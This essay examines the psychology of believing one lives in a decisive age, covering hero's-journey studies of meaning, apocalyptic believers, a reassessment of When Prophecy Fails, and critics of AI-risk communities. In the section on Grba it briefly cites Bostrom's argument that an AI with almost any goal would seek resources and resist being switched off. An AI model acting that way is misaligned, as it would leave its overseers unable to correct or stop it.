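Rogers and colleagues chose the hero's journey, a plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell described in 1949 and thought he had found in myths from all over the world. His version had 17 steps, some of which, such as meeting a goddess, rarely happen in real life. The researchers reduced them to seven elements. A protagonist with a clear identity experiences a shift in circumstances and sets out on a quest. Allies help the protagonist face a challenge, and overcoming it brings about a personal transformation. The protagonist's actions then leave a legacy that benefits other people.

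The researchers turned this plot into a scale of 21 statements, three for each element, such as "I am a hero on a journey" and "I will have a lasting impact on others". In Study 1, they gave the scale to 592 Americans who roughly matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Scores correlated at 0.74 with how meaningful people said their lives were.

That is a very high correlation, but the scale partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Someone who agrees with "My life has a clear objective" will also tend to report a sense of purpose. According to the supplement to *Seeing your life story as a Hero's Journey increases meaning in life*, the quest statements correlated at 0.84 with purpose. The correlation with overall meaning was 0.50 for the protagonist statements, which are about whether people think of their lives as stories, and only 0.25 for the challenge statements.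 The full scale still predicted meaning after the researchers accounted for nine related traits, such as grit, but adding it raised the share of variation explained only from 59% to 63%.

Study 2 avoided most of this overlap. In it, 414 people recorded their life stories, taking about three minutes on average, and research assistants rated how closely each story resembled a hero's journey. People with more heroic stories reported more meaning, but the correlation implied by the published figures is only about 0.17.

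For Study 3, assistants rated long interviews with 60 people in their mid-fifties from the Chicago area. The researchers measured flourishing by combining psychological well-being with a commitment to helping future generations. People whose stories had more elements of the hero's journey scored higher on flourishing, even after the researchers accounted for how often bad events in the stories led to good ones. But the assistants did not agree closely on their ratings, and a commitment to future generations is very similar to the legacy element of the hero's journey.

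### Rewriting a life

The later studies were experiments. Participants answered a short question about each element, such as what goal they had been striving for and who had helped them. Finally, they described how they might see themselves as "a hero on an epic journey". A comparison group wrote about ordinary features of their lives, such as two noticeable objects in their homes.

In Study 4, 240 people wrote their life story two days before the exercise and again right after it. Assistants rated the rewriting group's new stories as slightly closer to a hero's journey than the comparison group's, by 0.29 standard deviations. The groups differed more in how they saw their own lives, by 0.57 standard deviations.

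Study 5 tested whether the exercise also made life feel more meaningful. Among 381 people, those who had done it rated their lives 5.14 on average and the others 4.83, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had done the exercise would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 56% of the time. The exercise worked about equally well however meaningful people had found their lives the day before.

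Writing about household objects is a dull way to reflect on one's life, so many other exercises might have worked as well as the heroic one by comparison. Study 6 therefore divided 449 people into four groups. The first did the full exercise, and the second wrote about objects. The third answered the questions about the elements in random order, with nothing to connect them into a heroic story. The fourth described eight episodes in which they were or could be an "epic hero", without thinking about the elements. The table shows how meaningful each group found life afterwards.

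| | Thought about the elements | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as heroes | 5.73 | 5.49 |
| Did not | 5.46 | 5.20 |

Rogers and colleagues conclude that people benefit from the complete story. But the table suggests that each half of the exercise adds about a quarter of a point and that combining them adds nothing extra. The full exercise did not do significantly better than either half alone. The researchers also did not compare the hero's story with another plot, such as a romance or a tragedy.

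The people who wrote eight heroic episodes rated their writing as much less accurate than the other groups rated theirs. Seeing oneself as a hero was still linked to more meaning when the researchers accounted for accuracy. People may therefore get some meaning from a heroic story they do not think is true, which would make it a fiction rather than a myth in Kermode's sense.

The rewriting group scored higher on meaning in all six experiments that measured it, including two in the supplement, by about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations. One of these differences was not statistically significant. In another experiment, the researchers excluded 50 people from the rewriting group for careless or copied answers but only 19 from the comparison group, which may have left the rewriting group more diligent than the comparison group. Participants also answered right after the exercise, so the effect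 might fade within a day.

All the participants were Americans, and Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the taste for stories of triumph over adversity may be distinctly American or Western. If so, the hero's journey would be a poor explanation for a belief that people have held in many cultures.

### Seeing patterns

A story could make life more meaningful without affecting anyone's judgement. Study 7 comes closest to testing whether it affects judgement too. After either the rewriting exercise or the comparison task, 275 people copied out strings of letters such as XMXRTVTM, all of which followed hidden rules. They then saw 30 new strings, half of which followed the same rules. The researchers told them that some did and asked them to pick those out.

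The rewriting group picked an average of 12.33 strings and the comparison group 11.07. Rogers and colleagues treat the number of picks as a measure of how much meaning people saw in the letters. However, the rewriting group was no more accurate. The published averages imply that it picked about 0.7 more correct strings and about 0.6 more incorrect ones than the comparison group.

A general readiness to see patterns could make people more likely to believe they live in a decisive age. Someone less ready to see patterns than the bookkeeper might have concluded that the library had always had a shelter sign and that many teenagers avoid planning for college.

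Fifteen of the strings followed the rules. Both groups picked too few, but the rewriting group came closer to the right number, so it did not see too many patterns. If only five strings had followed the rules, the same readiness to see patterns would have been a mistake. Whether this readiness misleads people about history depends on how many of the connections they see are real, which believers and sceptics disagree about.

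The effect is also doubtful. Rogers and colleagues used a statistical test that assumes people's totals vary no more than random counts would. The totals varied about three times as much, so the test makes the effect look more certain than it is. If the groups were of equal size, an ordinary t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants could also judge up to 30 further strings, and the groups picked almost the same number of these, 7.20 and 7.11.

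In Study 1, people who scored higher on the scale believed slightly more in the paranormal, with a correlation of 0.22. Rogers and colleagues suggest that both come from a strong imagination, which would not necessarily mean poor judgement. Some people may also tend to agree with statements on questionnaires. The link was strongest for the protagonist statements, which are all worded so that agreeing raises the score.

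In Study 8, run in the summer of 2020, 267 people described the most important problem in their lives. The next day they did either the exercise or the comparison task, then reread what they had written. Those who did the exercise reported looking more for the positive side of the problem (by 0.26 standard deviations) and coping with it more resiliently (by 0.41). Everyone then wrote down what they planned to do about the problem over the next month, and assistants who rated the plans found no significant difference between the groups.

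The assistants' average ratings for creativity were 2.96 and 2.94, yet *To Lead a Meaningful Life, Become Your Own Hero*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers, reports that people dealt with obstacles more creatively after the exercise. The exercise seems to have made people feel more capable without improving their plans. A campaigner who saw herself as a hero might likewise feel surer that she could prevent a war without having a better idea of how to do it.

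Rogers and colleagues warn that people who see themselves as righteous heroes might become more narcissistic or more committed to misguided causes. They did not test either possibility, and they never asked participants to judge a forecast or weigh evidence about public events.

### What larger stakes would add

A hero's story does not have to take place at a decisive time in history. Rogers and colleagues count providing for one's family as a quest, and Scientific American gives the example of a young woman who moves to Los Angeles and starts a business. The bookkeeper could tell a story with all seven elements without mentioning nuclear war. Suppose her husband left when their son was small, and she decided to earn enough to keep the house. Her sister looked after the boy while she struggled through accounting classes at night. She discovered that she was more capable than she had thought,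 and her son will have an easier start in life than she did.

Preventing nuclear war would give her a quest that matters to everyone, whereas keeping the house matters to two people and will leave her needing another goal once she has paid for it. The new quest can also take in other parts of her life. Her accounting becomes useful to the disarmament group, so her hard years at night school can look like preparation. Her legacy would grow even more, because an easier start for her son might help her family for a generation or two, but preventing a war would benefit everyone born later. That would satisfy the need to matter about as fully as anything could.

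But a quest to shape world history is harder to tell as a hero's journey. The exercise asked people how they had become who they were today, so they already knew they had come through their troubles. Someone who thinks history is reaching its climax does not know how the story will end and has to imagine their legacy.

A hero's journey also has one protagonist, while thousands of people may work to prevent a war. In such a story, a woman who addresses envelopes for the disarmament movement is only one of the hero's allies. The plot suits a company founder better. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster, describes the work of technologists as a hero's journey.

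It is unknown whether the larger stakes would make her life feel more meaningful. Rogers and colleagues did not compare people with large quests to people with small ones. If providing for a family already gives people most of what they want from a story, they have little reason to want to live in a decisive age as well.

### People who do not live in stories

The philosopher Galen Strawson doubts that everyone wants their life to be a story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he rejects the claims that people normally experience their lives as stories and that living well requires it.

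Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally think of their inner self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. Episodic people do not, although they know they are the same human beings who once went to school. He considers himself relatively Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush toward him, but has no sense that this happened to the self that now remembers it. Strawson denies that this has anything to do with a bad memory. The novelist John Updike, for example, remembered his past in detail and still always felt that he was just beginning.

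Strawson relies on his own experience and on what writers have said about theirs. *Spectator to One's Own Life*, a reply to him, objects to how much weight he puts on this self-report. It also argues that an Episodic life would probably be fragmented and could not have integrity.

Lukić (2024), another critic, concludes that Strawson's view limits the narrative account of identity but cannot replace it. In *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, Hyvärinen easily recognises himself in the Episodic person and agrees that many claims about the narrative self go too far.

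None of this shows how many people are Episodic, and McAdams's interviews cannot easily show it either, because people will produce chapters if an interviewer asks them to describe their lives as a book. Rogers and colleagues' results partly support Strawson's claim that people can live well without a story. In Study 1, having a clear goal was more closely related to meaning than seeing one's life as a story was, and an Episodic person can have a goal.

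Strawson also suspects that people who want to give their whole life a shape have an unusual "sense of their own importance or significance". He offers little evidence for this, and he also says that some people start looking for a pattern because the disorder of their lives distresses them.

Strawson's remarks on what he calls revision bear more directly on belief. People who tell stories about themselves may change the facts without noticing. They often do it out of pride or shame, but a forgetful person who likes a coherent story may do it to fill the gaps. Strawson's example is John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes later showed that Dean was right about the positions people had taken but wrong about their exact words. Strawson sees no reason to think that pride or guilt explains most of these mistakes.

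If people look for patterns in public events as they do in their own lives, a liking for well-formed stories could lead them to believe they live in a decisive age even if they have no wish to be heroes. Someone who thinks of the twentieth century as a series of ever larger wars may expect one more, final war because the story seems incomplete without it. Episodic people should be less prone to this, at least if those who seek no pattern in their own lives also seek none in history. An Episodic volunteer might still address as many envelopes as the bookkeeper because she wants the missiles removed.

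## What is known about people who expect the world to end

Most research on the fear of death, the need to matter and life stories involves people with no particular view of how history will turn out. But a few psychologists and historians have studied people who expect the world to end, often soon. Anyone who expects it to end in their own lifetime holds some form of decisive-age belief, so studying these people can show more directly whether the proposed motives operate.

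### How many people expect the end

In the largest of these studies, *End of World Beliefs Are Common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then registered their plan in advance and gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third said the world would end in their lifetime. Their average age was 50, according to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), so many of them must have expected the end within about thirty years.

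People who expect the world to end mean different things by it. Matthew Billet told DW that some mean human extinction, some mean the destruction of the earth by something like a comet, and others mean that civilisation will collapse or change completely, perhaps into a utopia. A woman who expects Christ to return (the fulfilment form of the belief) and a man who expects everyone to die in a nuclear war (the catastrophe form) could therefore give the same answer when asked whether they expect the world to end.

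The questionnaire separates such people by measuring five beliefs: how soon the end will come, how far humans will cause it, how far a god or other supernatural force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Someone who holds the fork form and hopes to affect the outcome should score high on closeness, human causes and personal influence.

The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to think a god would cause the end of the world, and tended to see it more favourably. Nonreligious people thought it was further away than the religious groups did. An earlier study, *Apocalypse now* (2012), also found that religious people were more likely to expect to witness the end.

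This pattern fits poorly with the idea that people expect the end because their lives lack meaning. Religion is a source of meaning, so nonreligious people should have a greater need to find meaning elsewhere, yet they expect the end less. The simplest explanation is that many religious people learn about the end from their religion. Belief in a soul may also make the idea of the end easier to accept, as Lifshin and colleagues found with forecasts of extinction.

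### What believers think about global risks

After the questionnaire, each participant read about one of five types of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Examples included nuclear war, pandemics and unregulated AI. Participants rated how serious the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

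*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near rated the risks as more serious and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk, while those who thought a god would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These links remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

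The data are correlational, so they do not show that expecting the end changes how people see risks. A man who has read a lot about nuclear weapons may expect the end soon because he thinks nuclear war is a serious risk. His answers about the end of the world and about nuclear risk would then express almost the same opinion, and controlling for his personality or politics would not separate them.

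Billet also draws a broader conclusion than these results support. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a press release about the study, he says dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. But people in his survey who expected a near, human-caused end were more supportive of action. Both could be true if some people want the government to act but see no point in doing anything themselves.

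People who thought the end would be good were more willing to tolerate the harm from global risks, which makes sense if they expected something better to follow. But they were also more willing to support extreme action to deal with those risks. This is the most puzzling result, and Petrova reports that the researchers could not easily explain it.

Billet suggested to DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This could mean that the belief comforts people most when it gives them something to do and something to hope for, as the fork form does, but people can also tolerate a threat without feeling comforted. A believer might accept a war because she thinks its victims deserve it, or because she expects God to protect her family.

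Hellstrom, in *Eschatology and Religiosity Among Christians*, surveyed mostly Christian respondents and found that those who believed in the end times tended to have more hope but also more anxiety about death. The belief may still calm people, since anxious people may be more likely to adopt it and might be even more anxious without it. Hellstrom questioned each person only once, so the survey cannot show whether the belief raises or lowers anxiety.

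### Experiments on doomsday and meaning

The most direct test of whether expecting the end of the world makes life feel more meaningful is a Rutgers University master's thesis, *An existential function of doomsday* (Kaslon, 2019). Kaslon recruited 202 people online and measured how cynical they were and how much they felt their lives lacked meaning. Each participant then read an article presenting evidence either that the world would soon end or that bookstores would soon disappear. Kaslon predicted that the doomsday article would make life feel more meaningful to people who were cynical or who felt their lives lacked meaning, but it did not.

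The bookstore article was a sensible comparison because it also predicted the loss of something people might value. But a sample of 202 people is too small to reliably detect a small effect that occurs in only some of them. Reading an article is also very different from believing it for years. The bookkeeper of 1983 had a disarmament group to join and envelopes to address, and she may have got more meaning from these than from the forecast. Kaslon's result counts against the idea that a forecast of doom is enough to make life feel meaningful, but leaves open whether a life organised around preventing doom feels meaningful.

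A lack of meaning could also make people readier to believe that the world will end. *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, a conference poster by Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019), reports two experiments on this. In one, the researchers threatened the sense of meaning of some of the 141 students and strengthened it in the rest. The students then answered questions about an article on the apocalypse, such as whether it made a world-ending event in their lifetime seem realistically possible. Among students who had said that their lives had little meaning, those in the threatened group believed the article more. Students who already felt that their lives were meaningful showed no such difference.

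The theory of motivated belief predicts this result, but the result is fragile. The students disagreed slightly with the article on average, so the experiment did not produce many convinced believers. It also had no neutral group, so the threat may have increased belief, or strengthening people's sense of meaning may have reduced it. Either would suggest that the need for meaning matters, but only the first would show that a crisis of meaning can push someone towards the belief.

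The other experiment, with 206 students, compared a threat to meaning with a neutral task. Kaslon and his colleagues expected the threat to make cynical students keener on preparing for disaster, for instance by stockpiling guns, but it had no significant effect on them. It made the least cynical students less keen, as predicted. Even that result is hard to trust, because answers to the four questions about preparing were not very consistent with one another (their reliability was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect). Kaslon and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that both studies supported their argument.

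In *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism*, a master's thesis from Georgia Southern University, Good (2026) compared people focused on preventing losses with people focused on making gains, and people thinking abstractly with people thinking concretely. There were no significant differences in whether they thought the end was near or that people should prepare for it. A wish to avoid losses is not a need for meaning, so the result provides little evidence about that need. It does weaken the more general idea that a fearful or cautious frame of mind leads people to expect the end.

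### Living in apocalyptic time

Short experiments cannot reproduce the experience of living for months among people who expect the world to change any day. Richard Landes, a medieval historian at Boston University, tried to explain that experience in his book *Heaven on Earth*. The American Interest (2012) describes the book as an attempt to go beyond the history of such groups to a theory of what "being in the moment" is like for their members.

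Landes studies movements whose members believe that the world will be transformed and that this will happen soon, according to *Varieties of Apocalypse*, a review of Landes's book in First Things. The movements can be religious or secular. According to another review, in Religion Dispatches, members leave what Landes calls normal time and enter apocalyptic time, in which they see signs and symbols everywhere. Landes calls this state "semiotic arousal". A villager in this state might see a hailstorm, a quarrel between two bishops and a stranger's remark at the market as signs of the same approaching event.

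*Roosters Crow, Owls Hoot* (Landes, McGhee and O'Leary, 2005) adds that such believers pay close attention to suffering and injustice, which most people manage to ignore. Religious believers explain that God allows evil to flourish to test people, and that a day of judgement will put everything right. This explanation gives them a sense of coherence and gives history the kind of moral ending that Hayden White thought people wanted from it.

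Expecting the world to end may also take meaning away. TORCH's *The Apocalyptic Imagination*, an Oxford page about a talk, describes the end of the world as the only future event that matters to apocalyptic believers. A hailstorm can then seem important as a sign, while next year's harvest seems to matter less. If the bookkeeper had felt this way in 1983, she might have found the evening news fascinating and stopped saving for her son's college fees. Whether her life became more meaningful overall would depend on how much she had enjoyed the plans she dropped.

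Landes interprets, as a historian, what members of these movements did and wrote, and it is hard to tell from such records whether they believed first or saw the signs first. Some people may join because they already see patterns that others miss. His account still suggests how the belief could persist without satisfying any need. If a believer takes a missile crisis as a sign of the coming war, and a missile treaty as the false peace before it, no news can count against the prediction of war. Setting a date makes the prediction testable, because everyone can see when the date has passed.

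### When Prophecy Fails

Many people think that a failed prediction makes believers more committed, largely because of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her group beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe her.

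According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit anyone before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced a new message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The members, who had avoided reporters, now contacted them. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Members who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could reduce this discomfort by persuading others that it was true. The psychologists suggested that the spread of Christianity after the crucifixion might have a similar explanation.

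In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two chief supporters, published the prediction in a magazine in September and announced a book of her teachings. The researchers' notes from before the predicted date describe him and others working hard to convince five visiting boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

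The psychologists also helped cause the reaction they reported. The members regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a speech about keeping the faith, saying "I've given up just about everything" and "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. The psychologists and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

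The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting, and in 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers under another name, but the 24 volumes of her teachings they compiled contain no defense of the prophecy.

Kelly calls Martin's statement a recantation, which is a little too strong. Someone who says she never expected a physical rescue can still think the prophecy came true in another sense, and Laughead suggested that perhaps only their spirits had been lifted. This is a milder version of the reinterpretation that Festinger and his colleagues described. Kelly also found no record that Laughead or his wife formally gave up the prophecy. They stopped promoting it in print, but perhaps only because they were embarrassed.

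The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. He also thinks the book's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seems to believe. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones responds to similar criticism by saying that a great many experiments support the theory, and that it never implied belief always grows stronger after a failure or stays strong for ever. Festinger and his colleagues had set out five conditions for belief to grow stronger.

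Cognitive dissonance may therefore be real even if it rarely preserves belief in a failed prophecy. Kelly lists later studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions generally weakened conviction or recruitment. He argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. He thinks scholars have overestimated how often groups survive, partly because surviving groups are easier to study. The same problem affects Kermode's examples of people who recalculated the date of the end.

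Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failure if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on a leader's private revelations. A Christian whose prediction fails still has the Bible and a church. Similarly, when the flood that Martin and the Laugheads expected did not come, they kept their belief in extraterrestrials, which they had held before they met one another. If a need for meaning motivated them, it may have attached them to the wider belief and the company of people who shared it, neither of which depended on a date.

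Keeping a wider belief after a failed prediction can also be reasonable. A geologist who wrongly predicts an earthquake for next year has no reason to stop believing in earthquakes. Someone who believed in 1983 that nuclear weapons made theirs the decisive age in history could admit in 1990 that the war had not come when they expected and still think the weapons dangerous. We could judge whether they were responding to the evidence by checking whether seven years without that war had lowered their estimate of the danger at all.

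### Enjoying the end without believing in it

People who never really believed a predicted date for the end of the world are not troubled when it passes. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, argues that many people enjoy predictions of doom much as they enjoy fiction. Someone may become so absorbed in a television series about aliens in the ancient world that he says he believes it, although he doesn't. In Kermode's terms, he is enjoying a fiction, though a pollster would record it as a myth.

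Levy looks for two signs of this, poor evidence and inaction. A person who concludes that aliens built the pyramids because he can't think of another way they could have been built is probably not very concerned with whether the theory is true. In an international Ipsos poll from May 2012, 8% of respondents named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended, as the date of the apocalypse. As Levy points out, few of them seem to have made a last visit to their relatives or taken out large loans they expected never to repay.

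Even members of apocalyptic movements often do little that would leave them much worse off if the world went on. Thousands of Americans were associated with the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, but Levy notes that reports of members abandoning their businesses are few and mostly anecdotal. He contrasts such believers with climate scientists, who collect evidence under hostile scrutiny, worry about the future, and in some cases decide not to have children. He thinks a taste for apocalyptic stories explains very little of what these scientists believe. He suspects it explains some of the public interest in AI catastrophe, but thinks it is probably too soon to judge the experts who predict one.

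Inaction is weaker evidence than Levy suggests. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance the world will end in December has good reason to worry but would be foolish to take out a loan she could not repay. People also fail to act on things they fully believe, as when smokers keep smoking even though they know it may kill them. A person who thinks nobody can prevent the end may see no reason to change how he lives. Inaction is most revealing in people who hold the fork form, because they think that what people do now could save everyone.

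Choices about money would be a better test than answers to a pollster. Suppose researchers offered people $300 today or $1,000 in ten years. Someone who is 80% sure the world will end before then has at most a 20% chance of using the $1,000. It is therefore worth at most $200 to her on average, and she should take the $300. Some people would take it because they are poor or impatient, so the researchers would need to compare believers with similar people who do not expect the end. The participants in Billet and his colleagues' study risked nothing by supporting martial law in a questionnaire, so we cannot tell from their answers how many of those who expected the end would pass such a test.

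Michigan State University's health centre dismissed Laughead shortly before the predicted flood because he had tried to convert student patients. The dismissal is good evidence that he was sincere, but it may also have made the belief harder to give up. He had already lost his job when he told Riecken that he could not afford to doubt, and the loss would have been much easier to bear if the flood had come.

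## People who work on AI risk

Some people who work on AI risk expect machines more intelligent than humans within a few decades. They think such machines could kill everyone or end poverty and disease, and that people now alive will decide which. This is the fork form of decisive-age belief. Few versions offer believers more, because the outcome may come in their lifetimes, they can help decide it, and if it goes well they may live far longer than anyone has before.

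Not everyone who works on AI risk believes they live at the climax of history. An engineer may try to stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice because the advice hurts people, whatever she thinks about the long-run future. Critics mostly have two overlapping communities in mind, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some of them have concluded that they should work on AI.

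### What the critics say

The science journalist Adam Becker (not Ernest Becker, who wrote *The Denial of Death*) attacks Silicon Valley's ideas about the future in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In an interview about the book, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker said these ideas give believers moral absolution, a sense of meaning and a promise that they can transcend every limit, including death. He thinks they also persuade rich people that whatever makes them richer is good for humanity.

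Becker's main targets are executives and investors. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* names Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Marc Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz among them. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has funded a great deal of research on AI risk. The book also criticises rationalists and effective altruists. But Becker's description fits people who expect AI to take them to "an interstellar paradise" much better than people who expect it to kill them, because the second group has not escaped the fear of death.

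Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is harsher about the researchers, arguing that ideas such as superintelligence serve "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He also complains that scholars of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, prefer to study AI over dangers for which there is far more data. More usefully, he reads Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk as counting a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which puts a fair and sustainable world without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who accepts this definition has ruled out an ordinary future as a good outcome, so the future looks more like a choice between technological maturity and catastrophe.

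Grba is less convincing about the danger itself. He sees no reason to believe that software built for some other goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom doesn't assume it would. Bostrom argues that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. He may be wrong, but researchers can look for this behaviour in actual machines.

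In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares AI forecasts to a religious plot with six stages. The world is in a fallen state, a prophet gives a warning, a time of trials follows, humanity's survival comes into doubt, a higher power intervenes, and utopia begins. In the AI version, the trials include mass unemployment, and the researcher who makes the machine safe replaces the divine saviour. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

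Much of this plot also fits warnings that turned out to be correct. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to limit the gases. That story has a prophecy, a growing danger and a rescue that depended on experts. The plot also combines the beliefs of different people, since the utopia comes from optimists and the threat of extinction from pessimists. A pessimist who expects the rescue to fail has no utopia to look forward to.

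The critics' points are stronger together than separately. Suppose a young programmer has left her parents' religion and wants her life to count. She hears of a danger that threatens everyone, will reach a crisis before she is forty, and can be prevented only by people with her unusual skills. If they succeed, nobody she loves may ever have to die of old age. Belonging to the tiny group that decides the whole future would make her feel even more important than living in a decisive century would. She therefore has a motive to overestimate how powerful AI will be, how soon it will arrive and how much difference her research can make.

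This case shows how attractive the belief could be to someone like her, but none of the three critics compares believers with similar people who have heard the same arguments and remain unconvinced.

### Fieldwork on hope and despair

In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), the anthropologist Beth Singler describes some of the people who work on AI risk, whom she observed at a two-day conference at a British university and in discussions on LessWrong. The conference drew about 60 people, mostly young men studying philosophy or science. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. One speaker called for "phasing out suffering" and urged the young academics there to do more than write journal articles. When Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded like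 religious talk about God, they strongly denied it.

Singler mostly read LessWrong without taking part. Her main example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 named after the member who proposed it and a mythical creature that kills with a look. Roko argued that a future superintelligent machine might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned the subject, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

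Singler argues that anxiety underlies both the hope at the conference and the despair on the forum. She also suggests that people can find it reassuring to feel they know where AI is heading, even if they expect disaster. If so, the belief might appeal to people who find uncertainty harder to bear than bad news.

The fieldwork shows that such ideas can frighten people badly, but it offers less evidence about why people hold them. If both hope and despair are signs of anxiety, it is hard to see what reaction would count against the theory. Singler did not measure anyone's anxiety, and she did not set out to study people who work on AI risk. The conference was mainly about ethics, and anyone could join LessWrong.

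She also cites a 2016 survey of the forum's members. Their average age was 28, and 84.2% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without any. Some effective altruists have worried about this pattern in their own movement. One pointed out that many members grew up in strict religious communities, and that a story of salvation or destruction may take the place of the religion they left. The survey fits this idea, but many secular people come from religious families and have no strong opinion about AI. Billet and colleagues found that nonreligious Americans expect the world to end later than religious ones do, which also counts against the idea.

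### Doubts from inside

A rationalist who writes as Valentine has made a more personal version of the charge. He helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to think more clearly, after about a decade of trying to save the world. On his LessWrong profile, he says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In *Consider Chilling Out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) recalls his parents' view that every generation has its own terror about the end of the world. They had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later lived through the scares about the year 2000 and the Mayan calendar. His father thought people who could not face their own deaths projected that fear onto the world, an idea close to Ernest Becker's theory.

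Valentine doubts that death is the whole explanation. He suggests that some people carry pain from infancy, before they had words or a clear idea of other people, and that it affects how they see the whole world. When they tell one another how terrible the situation is, they feel that somebody has finally heard them. But nobody has comforted them, so they describe the situation as even worse.

He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever. AI catastrophe might likewise always seem closer than before. He proposed that if the situation still felt much the same in January 2028, the community should stop and consider whether distress was distorting its judgement. He accepts that the danger from AI is real and says he does not know whether his theory is true.

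Several commenters on *Consider Chilling Out in 2028* objected to its psychological argument. One called it too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why people are wrong without first showing that they are. Another said that the danger of building a superintelligence nobody can control does not depend on whether leading AI researchers "were held as a baby". A third claimed to be more traumatised than most people on the forum but expected advanced AI much later than most. That is only one person, but if Valentine's theory is right, people in more pain should usually expect disaster sooner, and researchers could test this.

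Another commenter proposed a motive that is almost the opposite of a need to matter. If the world is about to end, unpaid bills and dirty dishes seem unimportant, so the belief gives people an excuse to ignore them. According to Lawfare, Adam Becker suspects something similar on a larger scale, that dreams of unlimited energy and endless life let people avoid hard problems they would otherwise have to face. The excuse works best for someone who thinks the end is certain. It is a poor explanation for people who work seventy hours a week to prevent it, although working such long hours can also be an excuse to neglect chores.

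### Yudkowsky's reply to the charge of arrogance

People who say they are trying to save the world can sound grandiose, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned against this. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, answered this kind of criticism with an imaginary conversation set in 2010. His younger self is writing a Harry Potter story that he hopes will teach readers to reason well and eventually help to save the world. A masked stranger, Yudkowsky from 2014, tells him that it will become the most reviewed Harry Potter story on a site with more than 500,000 of them. When asked how likely this had seemed, the younger Yudkowsky says about 10%, while Pat Modesto, a sceptic, says 0.1% would be generous.

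Pat wants Yudkowsky to take the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar ones have usually turned out. Yudkowsky replies that a sceptic can almost always pick a group of similar projects that failed. Pat then says that being wrong feels just like being right. Yudkowsky answers that people say this only to those they already doubt, and that it applies equally to true and false beliefs. As for arrogance, he says he is not thinking about his own rank: "My mental world is about the book, not about me."

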